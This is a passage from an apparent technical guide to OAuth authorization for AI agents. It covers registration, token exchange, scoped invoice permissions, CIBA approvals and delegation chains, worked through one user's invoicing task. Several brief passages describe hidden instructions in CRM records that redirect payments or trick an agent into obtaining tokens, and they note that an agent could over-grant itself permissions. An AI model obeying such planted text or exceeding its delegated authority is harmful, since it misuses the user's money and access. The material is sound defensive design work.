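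The social network Bluesky used metadata documents before MCP adopted them. FusionAuth, which sells an authorization server, added them to its Enterprise plan in October 2026, according to The IT Nerd's *FusionAuth 1.70 Lets Companies Securely Open Their Apps to Customers’ AI Agents* (2026). In MCP, support for metadata documents is recommended but optional for both clients and authorization servers, so operators should check whether their users' products support them before turning off DCR.

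### Choosing a registration method

| Deployment | Suitable method | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own agents and services | Pre-registration | Someone must maintain each record |
| A public service open to hosted agents | Metadata documents with published keys | Users must recognize the domain |
| A service that accepts only approved outside agents | Metadata documents from an allowlist of addresses or domains | An administrator must review each newcomer |
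| Mobile apps | Metadata documents with client attestation | The developer must run a backend and depends on Apple and Google |
| Desktop and command-line tools | Metadata documents with `localhost` warnings | Another local program can impersonate the tool |
| An industry with a shared authority | OpenID Federation | Someone must run the authority and vet members |
| Software under development | Pre-registration or a temporary hosted address | Users should not trust it like a finished product |
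| Older clients that support nothing else | DCR with an allowlist of redirect URIs | Names are unverified and records accumulate |

A company can also use its identity provider to control centrally which MCP servers employees may access. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June 2026 that the extension for this was stable.

For Ana's task, the employer runs both the assistant and the CRM's authorization server, so it can pre-register the assistant with that server. The billing company can accept the assistant's metadata document, require a signature that verifies with the published key, and show `assistant.employer.example` on the approval page. If many of the billing company's customers work for the same employer, it can add the employer's domain to an allowlist and warn only about domains it doesn't know.

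## Granting an agent part of a user's authority

Registration gives the assistant an identifier at the billing company but no access to anyone's invoices. The billing service must also determine whose authority each request uses. The assistant can act as itself, impersonate Ana, or act as her delegate.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation by whether the receiving service can tell the agent from the user. An impersonator has the user's rights within defined limits and is indistinguishable from the user. A delegate exercises some of the user's rights but keeps its own identity.

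| How the assistant acts | Whose permissions apply | What the billing service can log | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| As itself | The assistant's | "sales-assistant created invoice 88" | Scheduled jobs that no particular person requested |
| Impersonating Ana | Ana's, within the token's limits | "Ana created invoice 88" | Older services that can't process a second identity |
| As Ana's delegate | Ana's, within the token's limits and any rules for the assistant | "sales-assistant created invoice 88 for Ana" | Tasks that a user requested |

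Both halves of Ana's task call for delegation, because she asked for the work and the assistant's model chose the calls. No particular employee requests a nightly search for overdue invoices, so the assistant can use the client credentials grant for such work. Kasselman and colleagues also allow a signed assertion with the agent as its subject.

Impersonation is safer than sharing Ana's session because the authorization server can limit the token to one scope, a few minutes or a single use. But, as with a shared session, the billing service's log doesn't show that the assistant was involved. The authorization server's log might show that the assistant requested the token, but an investigator would have to match entries from both systems, possibly at two companies.

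### Token exchange, parameter by parameter

Suppose Ana reaches the assistant through her employer's sales portal. The portal calls the assistant with an access token whose audience is the assistant, so the CRM server would reject that token. Token exchange lets the assistant trade it for one that the CRM server accepts. The assistant sends this request to the employer's authorization server (encoding and client authentication removed):

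```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.employer.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=<the token the portal sent, about Ana>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=<the assistant's own signed token>
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://crm.employer.example
&scope=crm.read
```

| Parameter | Meaning | Required? |
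|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Marks the request as a token exchange | Yes |
| `subject_token` | Identifies the person the request is for, here Ana | Yes |
| `subject_token_type` | The kind of token, so the server knows how to check it | Yes |
| `actor_token` | Identifies the party that will act, here the assistant | No |
| `actor_token_type` | The kind of actor token | Only with an actor token |
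| `resource` or `audience` | The target service's address, or a name both sides know | No |
| `scope` | The permissions wanted | No |
| `requested_token_type` | The kind of token wanted in return | No |

A client can list several services and several scopes, but every scope then applies at every service. A request for `read` and `write` at both the CRM and the calendar covers four permissions, even if the assistant needs only to read one and write to the other.

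The authorization server also has to decide whether this assistant may act for Ana. Her token can carry the answer in a field called `may_act`:

```
"sub": "ana-5521",
"may_act": { "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/sales-assistant" }
```

The server compares the party named in `may_act` with the subject of the actor token. If the employer's lunch-menu bot got hold of Ana's token and presented it with its own actor token, the names would differ and the server could refuse. `may_act` only identifies a party, so any limits on that party, such as an expiry date or a restriction to one service, have to come from the server's policy. Servers can also use their own rules to decide without `may_act`.

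If the checks succeed, the assistant receives a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://crm.employer.example",
  "sub": "ana-5521",
  "client_id": "sales-assistant",
  "scope": "crm.read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465700,
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/sales-assistant" }
}
```

Ana is still the subject, and `act` identifies the assistant as the current actor. The CRM server can apply rules to both, for example by blocking the assistant from exporting records that Ana could export herself. When one agent passes work to another, the `act` fields nest to form a chain.

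A developer can accidentally set up what Jones and colleagues call impersonation by omitting the actor token, which leaves the server with no separate party to record. Even if the request includes an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names the actor. The assistant should treat the new token as opaque, so it wouldn't notice if the actor were missing. An operator should therefore check the CRM server's log after a test call.

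The server should also require the assistant to authenticate as a client. Otherwise, anyone who stole Ana's token could trade it for tokens at other services.

### When `client_id` is enough

Kasselman and colleagues use the `sub` field of an ordinary access token to identify the user and the `client_id` field to identify the agent, so the employer needs no token exchange or new field. If the assistant has its own registration, an `act` field would mostly repeat what is in `client_id`.

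The arrangement fails when one registration covers several agents. Suppose the sales portal registers once, as `sales-portal`, and runs separate agents for quotes, invoices and forecasts. Every token would carry the same `client_id`, so an administrator couldn't tell which agent had made a bad call, or write a rule for only one agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, gives this as one reason to name the actor explicitly. The other reasons are that requests can pass through intermediate services and tokens can cross between organizations.

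His draft also fills in details that token exchange left open. It requires an issuer inside `act`, because two companies might both have an agent called `invoice-bot`. It recommends a second field for the type of actor:

```
"act": {
  "iss": "https://identity.employer.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://employer.example/sales-assistant",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
}
```

With the type field, the billing service could require a person's approval whenever any agent exceeds a certain amount, without keeping a list of agents. But the draft leaves each organization to decide which agents may act for which users. The draft was an individual proposal, and its April 2026 version was set to expire on 1 November.

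### Naming the agent on the approval page

Token exchange starts from a token about Ana, but it doesn't specify how the client gets that token or give Ana a page where she can approve a particular agent. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) tried to add this approval step to the authorization code flow with two parameters.

1. The sales portal sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with the usual values and `requested_actor=invoice-agent`.
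2. The server checks that it recognises the agent. Its approval page should show the portal, the agent and the scopes.
3. Ana agrees, and the server ties the authorization code to her, the portal and the agent.
4. The portal redeems the code with its PKCE verifier and an `actor_token` from the agent.
5. The server confirms that the actor token belongs to the agent Ana approved. It issues a token with Ana in `sub`, the portal in a client field and the agent in `act`.

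If the portal tried to substitute its forecasting agent at step 4, the server would refuse. This is an improvement for a portal with several agents, because Ana may trust one and not another.

The draft has gaps, however. It makes the approval page optional, although user consent is its main purpose. The server must already recognise the agent, so the registration problem returns when the agent deals with an unfamiliar billing company. The portal, not the agent, sends the final request with the token, so the log would name the invoicing agent even if the portal had made the call on its own. The draft expired in February 2026.

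| Arrangement | What the service can log | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in `client_id` | The user and the registered application | The application |
| Token exchange with `act` | The user, the application and the agent | Depends on how the client got the user's token |
| `requested_actor` draft | The user, the application and the agent | The application and the agent, if the server shows a page |

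### Three credentials for user, agent and grant

South, Marro and colleagues proposed a more elaborate scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025), nine months before South's whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation. The scheme builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that handles user logins. Ana logs in to an OpenID provider, registers her agent there, and then signs a statement of what the agent may do.

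| Credential | Contents | How a service checks it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who Ana is | The provider's signature |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's identifier, and optionally its abilities, limits and documentation | The agent's registration with the provider |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do for Ana and until when, with references to the other two tokens | Ana's signature and the tokens it refers to |

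A service that trusts the provider can verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for Ana, and that she gave it the permission it is using, but it can't verify that the agent will do what she wants. The references stop someone from attaching Ana's delegation token to a different agent.

An ordinary access token doesn't include a description of the agent's limits. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's text-only agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. A specialist's assessment is on video, so the agent ignores it and makes a diagnosis from the written records alone. It adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received a description of this limit, it could have requested a human review.

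There is also a legal argument for the scheme. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a representative's actions can bind a person if outsiders reasonably believe the representative has that person's permission. A signed delegation gives the billing company better evidence of permission than appearances alone. It could also help Ana if an agent exceeded a limit that the company could have read.

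Ana would need a signing key that the billing company could connect to her, which ordinary OAuth users don't have. According to the paper, she would also have to log in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider could track which services her agent visits. Presenting the delegation token directly would avoid the repeated logins but weaken the checks on whether the token is still current. The alternative is verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium format that lets Ana reveal only selected facts without involving a central provider each time. This format has less existing support for renewing and revoking access.

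Later IETF drafts have mostly kept the aim but dropped the separate credentials. Drafts by Kasselman and colleagues and by McGuinness have the authorization server put the user, the agent and the permissions in one access token, which existing services can check more easily. The November 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that records linking users, agents and permissions only support a decision, and the service still has to enforce the limits. South and colleagues had listed this dependence on the service as a weakness of their own scheme.

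### Permission for one invoice

Suppose the billing company offers a single scope, `billing.write`, for creating, changing and cancelling invoices. Ana wants one invoice, for one customer, for up to $500. A token with `billing.write` allows far more than that.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, let a client describe the permission in a structured parameter called `authorization_details`. The assistant's request might contain:

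```
[
  {
    "type": "https://billing.example/invoice",
    "locations": ["https://api.billing.example"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "customer": "412",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "500.00" },
    "max_invoices": 1
  }
]
```

Only `type` is mandatory. `locations` and `actions` are standard optional fields, and the billing company would define the last three itself.

| | `billing.write` | The request above |
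|---|---|---|
| Customers | All that Ana can invoice | Customer 412 |
| Amount | Any that Ana can invoice | Up to $500 |
| Number of invoices | Any number until the token expires | One |
| Changing or cancelling invoices | Allowed | Refused |
| What Ana reads before approving | "Manage your billing" | "Create one invoice for customer 412, up to $500" |

The narrower request still doesn't specify which bank account the customer will pay into, so a hidden instruction could redirect the payment. The standard's example of a bank transfer includes the recipient's account number, and the billing company should add a similar field.

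The authorization server records what Ana approved and makes it available to the billing service, either in the token or in response to a query. The billing service must compare each new invoice with the approved customer and amount, and keep track of whether the assistant has already used its one permitted invoice. If the service reads only the scope field, it won't enforce these limits.

An API can let the assistant leave a field blank for the user to complete on the approval page. Ana could choose the bank account there without involving the model, and the server would add her choice to the permission.

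This requires more work than adding a scope. The billing company has to define the request type, write an approval page for it and program the checks. The authorization server must reject types and fields it doesn't know, so a request designed for one company may fail at another. Lodderstedt and colleagues also explain that there is no general way to tell whether one request would grant more access than another. If Ana has already approved invoices up to $500 for customer 412, whether a request for two invoices of $200 needs new approval depends on the API, so the server needs rules for each type.

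Agents have a further difficulty because they may first encounter an API during a task. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard does not describe to clients what a request type must contain. Developers now have to arrange this in advance. The June 2026 draft proposes machine-readable descriptions and an error response that identifies which details were insufficient.

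The request also passes through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. The assistant can prevent this by signing the request, or by sending the details directly to the authorization server and passing only a reference through the browser.

### Asking for permissions as the task needs them

The assistant needs `crm.read` before it can determine what to invoice. With incremental consent, it requests that permission first and requests the invoice permission only when it has a customer and an amount. If the CRM lookup shows that the customer has already received an invoice, the assistant never requests the invoice permission.

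The receiving service can trigger the second request. In the flow that Senarath and Dissanayaka describe, a call without sufficient permission gets this reply:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  required_scope="billing.write"
```

The client then sends Ana to the approval page and repeats the call with the new token. But a client shouldn't automatically request every scope a service lists, because a badly written or malicious service could list five when one would do. The assistant's operator can limit the scopes for each kind of task and send any request beyond that limit to an administrator instead of Ana.

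Incremental consent avoids broad grants but interrupts the user more often. To keep users from approving prompts unread, South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and prompts only for rare or sensitive ones. Late requests can also leave tasks half finished. If the assistant changes the CRM record to "invoiced" and Ana then refuses to approve the invoice, the record is wrong. The assistant should get all the approvals it expects to need before it changes anything.

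### Approval on a second device

Ana may be away from her computer when the assistant needs approval. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a procedure (CIBA) that doesn't need her browser. The assistant contacts the authorization server directly, and the server contacts Ana on another device, usually her phone.

```
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
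Host: login.billing.example

scope=openid
&login_hint=ana@employer.example
&binding_message=K7-2041
&requested_expiry=3600
&authorization_details=<the invoice request above>
&client_assertion=...
```

1. The server authenticates the assistant and returns an identifier, `auth_req_id`, without waiting for Ana.
2. It sends a notification to her phone.
3. Ana logs in there and reads the request. She approves or refuses it.
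4. The assistant collects the access token, or an error if she refused or took too long.

The assistant can collect the result in three ways. In poll mode, it polls the server repeatedly and slows down if the server instructs it to. In ping mode, the server notifies the assistant when the result is ready. In push mode, the server sends the tokens themselves, so the assistant has to confirm that they match its request. Ping mode probably suits an agent best, because the assistant doesn't have to keep polling during the hours Ana might take to answer, and it still authenticates itself before it receives the token.

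CIBA's designers mainly had other situations in mind, such as a bank teller identifying a customer at the counter. Two of its safeguards work less well for an absent user. The binding message is a short code that appears on both devices so that the customer can confirm both are part of the same transaction. Ana sees only her phone, so she has nothing to compare the code with. CIBA also supports a secret user code, which a client must supply before the server will contact the user. If Ana isn't there to type it, the assistant has to store it, and an attacker who takes over the assistant gets the code too.

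Ana therefore has to rely mostly on the details shown on her phone. If the message shows the customer, the amount and the destination account, she can recognise a mistake, which she couldn't do from a scope name alone. Including her original request and the time she made it would also help, though the billing company would know these only from the assistant.

Another limitation, identified by Kasselman and colleagues, is that only the client can start CIBA. This fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through an operation. For example, if the billing service finds that an invoice exceeds the customer's credit limit and needs Ana to confirm it, the service can't start the procedure itself. It has to stop, return an error and rely on the assistant to ask her.

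### Why a click in the agent's window is not authorization

Many agents show their own prompt before they use a tool, such as "Create invoice for $480? Allow / Cancel". The billing service receives only the assistant's request, which would look the same if Ana had clicked "Cancel" or had seen no prompt.

The assistant's software draws the window, chooses the words and interprets the answer, so an attacker who controls that software can show Ana an invoice for $48 and submit one for $480. If Ana uses the billing company's approval page instead, the company's own server displays the request, authenticates her and issues a token for exactly what she approved. The billing service can verify that token without relying on what the assistant reports.

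Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid agents to treat local confirmation as sufficient authorization. The agent should turn it into an approval at the authorization server, for instance through CIBA. They also recommend that users log in with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey. If the agent controls Ana's browser, a separate phone also helps because the agent can't press the button there.

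Local prompts still help catch honest mistakes. If the assistant already holds a token for one invoice up to $500, it can use its own prompt to ask Ana whether $480 is right. She can reject a wrong amount, and the token limits the damage if the prompt fails. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

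### From an ordinary request to permissions

Ana types "Invoice Northwind for the September work." Someone or something has to translate this into `authorization_details` that allow reading customer 412's record and creating one invoice for at most $500. Kasselman and colleagues call the task a mission and expect the agent to translate it before requesting access, but their draft doesn't cover how.

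The sentence doesn't contain the amount, and "Northwind" may match three customers. There may also be several ways to do the job. The assistant could look up one record, or it could export the whole customer list and search it. Both plans produce the same invoice, but the second requires far more access, so the permissions the assistant needs depend partly on which plan it chooses.

In South and colleagues' proposal, the user describes an agent's limits in ordinary language, a language model converts them into formal rules, and the user reviews the result. Ordinary software then enforces the rules. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on the directories for "projectAlpha" but not on financial folders. The model lists the project's directories, adds a rule that denies access to `financials2023`, and gives the user a chance to correct it.

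One approach separates limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as one folder or one database table. Software can check whether a file is in a folder, but not whether an action contributes to a good report. The approach therefore uses resource limits as the foundation and treats task instructions as guidance. If a hidden instruction later deceives the model, the model still can't open a folder that the rules exclude.

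The conversion into rules is the weak point. A model might miss a financial folder with an unusual name, and Ana might not notice the omission in a list of 60 directories. Someone could also hide an instruction in text that the model reads while writing the rules. The rules become outdated when a colleague adds a new folder. South and colleagues left testing the accuracy of the conversion to future work.

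More recent systems attack different parts of the problem, according to the November 2026 survey:

| System | Method | Where it could go wrong in Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| El Helou and colleagues | Issues tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task | "Invoice" might match both creating and cancelling invoices |
| MiniScope | Selects permissions that cover a proposed plan | If the plan exports every customer, so do the permissions |
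| Conseca | Derives rules only from context that someone has marked as trusted | Someone has to decide whether the CRM record counts as trusted |
| Janus | Applies the user's standing rules, then passes undecided calls to an assistant that can ask the user | An old rule might allow an unusual invoice |

Conseca's restriction addresses a problem that better models alone won't remove. The assistant has to read the CRM record to learn the amount, so text in that record will influence the permission it requests. According to the survey, information can inform a decision without having authority to approve it. The CRM record can therefore supply the $480 figure, but a sentence in it saying that Ana's limit is now $5,000 doesn't raise her limit.

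If a model chooses too few permissions, the call fails and someone notices, but if it chooses too many, the task succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. If a company ran 10,000 agent tasks a day and the model granted too much in 1% of them, there would be 100 excessive grants a day with no error messages. The survey concludes that completing a task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its authority, and that tests should also examine which unauthorized actions remained possible. A useful experiment on choosing scopes would therefore report excessive and missing permissions separately. An experiment on user approval would include some excessive requests and count how many people refused them.

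For routine work, a company can avoid most of the translation by writing a template for each common task, with blanks for the customer and the amount. The model would only choose the template and fill in the blanks. Ordinary code would check that the customer number exists and belongs to Ana's region, and Ana would see the completed request on her phone. If no template fitted her request, the assistant would have to ask her or an administrator before requesting any access.

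## Passing authority on to other services and agents

The program that receives Ana's token often has to call other programs. Suppose her employer runs a customer-summary tool, an MCP server that combines CRM records with old emails. The assistant calls the summary tool, which must call the CRM server and the mail server on her behalf.

### Forwarding the token

The tool's developer may be tempted to copy the token from the incoming request into the outgoing ones, an error that MCP's documentation calls token passthrough. The bug report *Token passthrough violates MCP specification* describes how `rmcp-openapi-server`, a program that connects MCP clients to ordinary web APIs, forwarded each client's `Authorization` header unchanged to the service behind it.

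Passthrough works only if the summary tool, the CRM server and the mail server all accept the same token. An attacker who breaks into the summary tool can therefore collect tokens from everyone who uses it and present them directly to the other two servers. If 300 employees call the tool in one morning, the attacker gains the access that all 300 have to customer records and email.

Token passthrough causes problems even without a break-in. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the CRM server's log may show the wrong source for requests, because the token doesn't identify the tool that sent them. A client that holds a token the CRM server accepts can also call the server directly, bypassing any rate limits the tool applies. And a tool that forwards tokens without checking them will forward stolen ones too, so a thief can use it as a relay.

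### One token for each service

The remedy is to restrict each token to one audience. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) defines the `resource` parameter, which a client uses to tell the authorization server where it will use a token. The assistant would send `resource=https://summary.employer.example`, and the authorization server would put that address in the token's `aud` field. If an attacker stole the token from the summary tool, the CRM server's audience check would reject it.

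The address should cover the whole API the client needs and nothing more. If the billing company serves many customers from one host, the address should include the part that identifies the customer, such as `https://api.billing.example/employer/`. Otherwise, one customer could use a token it had received to access another's data. A client may list several services in one request, but Campbell and colleagues encourage it to list only one, because any service that receives a shared bearer token can use it at the others.

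An authorization server that ignores `resource` may issue a token with no audience restriction, according to IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026). The CRM server must therefore reject any token that has no audience or the wrong one.

Even with audience checks, an attacker who controls the summary tool can request any token that the authorization server would give the tool. But those tokens cover only the services and scopes on the tool's list, the authorization server logs each request, and an administrator can disable the tool.

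Model Context Protocol requires a separate token, issued by the upstream authorization server, when an MCP server calls an OAuth-protected API behind it. The rule forbids token passthrough but doesn't specify how the server should get the second token. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) objected that the June 2025 specification had no standard method for this, and that the official MCP servers of Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each took a fixed key from their settings. Using a shared key avoids sending Ana's token to the wrong service, but the API receives nothing showing that the request was made for her.

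### A procedure for each kind of hop

OAuth and its extensions do have methods that keep Ana's identity in the request. The right one depends on who runs the two programs.

| Hop | Method | Who issues the new credential |
|---|---|---|
| Summary tool to CRM server, under one authorization server | Token exchange | The employer's authorization server |
| Between the billing company's internal services | Transaction token | A token service inside the billing company |
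| Employer's assistant to the billing service | Identity chaining | The employer's authorization server issues a grant; the billing company's issues the access token |

In the first case, the summary tool exchanges the token it received for one with the scope `crm.read` that only the CRM server accepts. It makes a second exchange for the mail server.

The second case arises because the billing service is probably several programs. One receives the request, another calculates tax, and a third writes to the ledger. If the first passes Ana's access token to the others, an attacker who finds it in the tax program's crash dump could use it to create an invoice for a larger amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token at the entrance for a transaction token. The transaction token contains a unique transaction number, Ana's identity, details of the caller such as its network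 address, and details of the transaction, here customer 412 and $480. It expires quickly, and the internal services won't accept it for another transaction or a different amount. It also doesn't work as an access token at the entrance. If the ledger has to call an outside service, it can exchange the transaction token for an access token for that service.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues, 2025) specifies a way to preserve identity and authorization information across trust domains in calls between organizations. The assistant exchanges its current token at the employer's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the billing company's authorization server. It then presents the grant to the billing company's server and receives an access token. The billing company must already trust the employer's signing keys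 and know which of its accounts belongs to Ana.

### The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant

Many companies already have most of that trust because their employees log in to outside services through the company's identity provider. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) build on this single sign-on in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. They call the grant an ID-JAG and the overall pattern Cross-App Access. MCP uses the grant in an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

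Suppose Ana's employer has become a regular customer of the billing company and has set up single sign-on there. The flow then has four stages.

Ana logs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.

**Policy decision.** The assistant asks the identity provider for a grant (encoding and client authentication removed):

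```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.employer.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&audience=https://login.billing.example
&resource=https://api.billing.example
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
&scope=invoices.create
&subject_token=<Ana's ID token>
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
```

Here `audience` is the billing company's authorization server and `resource` is the API behind it. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this assistant. It then applies the administrator's rules, such as "members of the sales group may create invoices through the sales assistant". It can remove scopes from the request or require Ana to log in again with a stronger method.

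**Short-lived grant.** If the rules allow the request, the identity provider returns a signed JWT:

```
Header
{ "typ": "oauth-id-jag+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "kid": "idp-4" }

Claims
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "ana-5521",
  "aud": "https://login.billing.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.employer.example/oauth/client.json",
  "resource": "https://api.billing.example",
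  "scope": "invoices.create",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "jti": "g-44d0"
}
```

This grant lasts 300 seconds, as in the draft's sample response. The billing service won't accept it because the grant is addressed to the authorization server.

**Access token.** The assistant sends the grant to the billing company's authorization server and authenticates itself there. The server verifies the grant's signature, confirms that the grant names it as the only audience, and checks that the grant's `client_id` matches the program that just authenticated. It then finds Ana's account, applies its own rules, and issues an access token. Ana never sees a page from the billing company during the process.

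The `client_id` has to be the assistant's identifier at the billing company, which may differ from its identifier at the employer. The identity provider would normally keep a list matching the two. A client ID metadata document makes the list unnecessary because the same web address identifies the assistant in both places.

Parecki and colleagues advise servers to offer this flow only to confidential clients. A desktop program without credentials should send the user to an ordinary approval page. The billing company's server also shouldn't issue a refresh token. Once the grant expires, the assistant has to get another from the identity provider, which applies the employer's current rules each time.

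### Who gains control when the consent screen disappears

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise Managed Auth* describes repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest complaints from companies that use the protocol. If 1,000 employees each connect 12 servers, they face 12,000 approval pages in total. With the extension, an administrator makes 12 decisions and assigns them to groups.

The employer gains the most, because its administrators can decide which servers the assistant may reach, keep one record of those decisions, and prevent employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* points out that agents often connect without an administrator's knowledge or with hard-coded credentials. The employer also has a good claim to make these decisions, since the customer records and invoices belong to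 it and not to Ana.

Ana loses the chance to refuse. She may not know that the assistant can create invoices in her name, because the administrator enabled it for the whole sales group. If a hidden instruction in a customer record manipulates the assistant's model, the assistant can get a billing token while she is logged in, without showing her an approval page that might have made her suspicious. The billing company no longer gets her direct confirmation, though it can still reject or narrow any grant.

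The employer's rules also become a single point of failure. An administrator who picks too broad a scope grants it to everyone in the group, including people who never use the billing service. According to MCP's documentation, the extension is meant for companies, and individual consent is ideal for consumer applications.

The extension makes phishing through false approval pages harder only if the billing company turns off the ordinary approval flow for the employer's accounts. Otherwise, an attacker can still send Ana a link to that flow. For large invoices, the billing company can also keep asking Ana to approve the specific transaction on her phone, so that the extension replaces only the approval that connects the assistant. The grant can express this distinction because it can carry `authorization_details` with a customer and an amount instead of a broad scope.

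Removing an employee's access at the identity provider immediately stops only new grants, although MCP's documentation describes the removal as immediate. The sample access tokens in the ID-JAG draft last 24 hours, so a token that the billing company issued just before the removal could work until the next day. The billing company should choose a much shorter lifetime.

Adoption is at an early stage. When the extension became stable in June 2026, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Anthropic and Visual Studio Code had added it to their clients, and seven services, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma, supported it on their servers. *Enterprise Managed Auth* describes Anthropic's version as a beta with a waitlist. The extension is useful only where the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it. ID-JAG is also still a draft, and its May 2026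 version expired on 22 November.

### Recording a chain of agents

Identity chaining gets Ana's identity to another company, but several agents may handle her request along the way. Suppose the billing company offers specialist agents of its own. Ana's assistant asks the invoicing agent to add materials and travel to an invoice, and the invoicing agent asks an expenses agent to handle the travel. The token that the expenses agent sends to the billing service could contain:

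```
"sub": "ana-5521",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://billing.example/expenses-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://billing.example/invoice-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.employer.example/oauth/client.json"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the call, and each inner one identifies the agent before it. Under the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, access decisions may consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor; earlier actors are included only for information. The billing service may therefore refuse a request because the expenses agent is making it, but not because the sales assistant appears deeper in the chain.

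An operator who wants a rule about earlier actors has to apply it when the authorization server issues the token. For example, the server could refuse to give the expenses agent a token for any request that began with an outside agent. This is a sensible point to apply the rule because the server handles each exchange. But the server signs the token as a whole, and the nested fields have no signatures of their own, so the billing service has to trust the server to have copied the earlier names correctly.

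### A $500 limit across three hops

The chain should also include Ana's spending limit. Suppose she approves up to $500 for customer 412. The assistant bills $300 for consulting and passes the remaining $200 of the limit to the invoicing agent for materials and travel. The invoicing agent bills $150 for materials and passes on the remaining $50.

| Agent | Limit in its token | Bills itself | Passes on |
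|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| Invoicing agent | $200 | $150 | $50 |
| Expenses agent | $50 | $50 | Nothing |

At each exchange, the billing company's authorization server reads the limit in the token it receives and calculates the new one:

`new limit = min(limit requested, limit in the presented token)`

If the invoicing agent requests a $300 token for the expenses agent, the server issues one for min(300, 200) = $200, which is too much for a taxi fare but still within the invoicing agent's own authority. If the expenses agent requests $300 using a $50 token, it gets $50. The server could instead refuse requests that exceed the limit, which would alert the operator to a faulty agent. Token exchange doesn't include the minimum rule, so the operator has to program it, along with checks that the customer and currency stay the same.

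The rule stops any single agent from exceeding its limit, but it doesn't limit the total. The assistant still holds a token for $500 after it passes on $200, and the invoicing agent still holds one for $200. If all three spent their full limits, Ana's customer would receive invoices for:

`$500 + $200 + $50 = $750`

To prevent this, the billing service has to keep a running total for Ana's original approval and check every invoice against it, so each token must contain that approval's ID. The service also has to update the total and approve the invoice in one step. Otherwise, if $200 remains and two agents each request $150 at the same moment, the service could read the total for both requests before updating it and approve $300.

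### Tokens that a holder can narrow offline

In the arrangement above, every agent has to contact the authorization server before it can pass on authority. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token add restrictions without contacting anyone. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes a keyed hash (an HMAC), and each later holder uses the previous result as the key for the next restriction:

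```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "approval 77, customer 412")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 500")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 200")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 50")
```

The expenses agent receives the four pieces of text and `s3`. The billing service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result with `s3`, and check that the invoice meets every restriction. The expenses agent can't remove the $50 restriction because it would need `s2`, which it can't calculate from `s3`. It could add "amount <= 5000", but the $50 restriction would still apply.

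Verifying a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can create new macaroons. This suits a company that issues and checks its own tokens, but not two companies that don't fully trust each other. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and the token comes with a one-time private key that the holder can use to sign another block of restrictions. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check every block, so it can verify tokens without being able to create them.

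| | Central authorization server | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pass on authority, an agent needs | A request to the server | A local calculation | A local calculation |
| Who can verify the result | Any service with the server's public key, or by asking the server | Only holders of the secret key | Any service with the issuer's public key |
| Can the issuer refuse a hop? | Yes | No | No |
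| Does the issuer have a record of each hop? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the token limit total spending? | No | No | No |

Load and availability are better reasons than speed to choose the offline formats. An agent that starts 500 helpers at once would send the authorization server 500 requests, and an outage there would stop all of them. With a macaroon or Biscuit, the agent could prepare 500 narrower tokens itself. Avoiding the exchanges would save little time. If each took 40 milliseconds, three would add 0.12 seconds to a task in which a single model call often takes several seconds.

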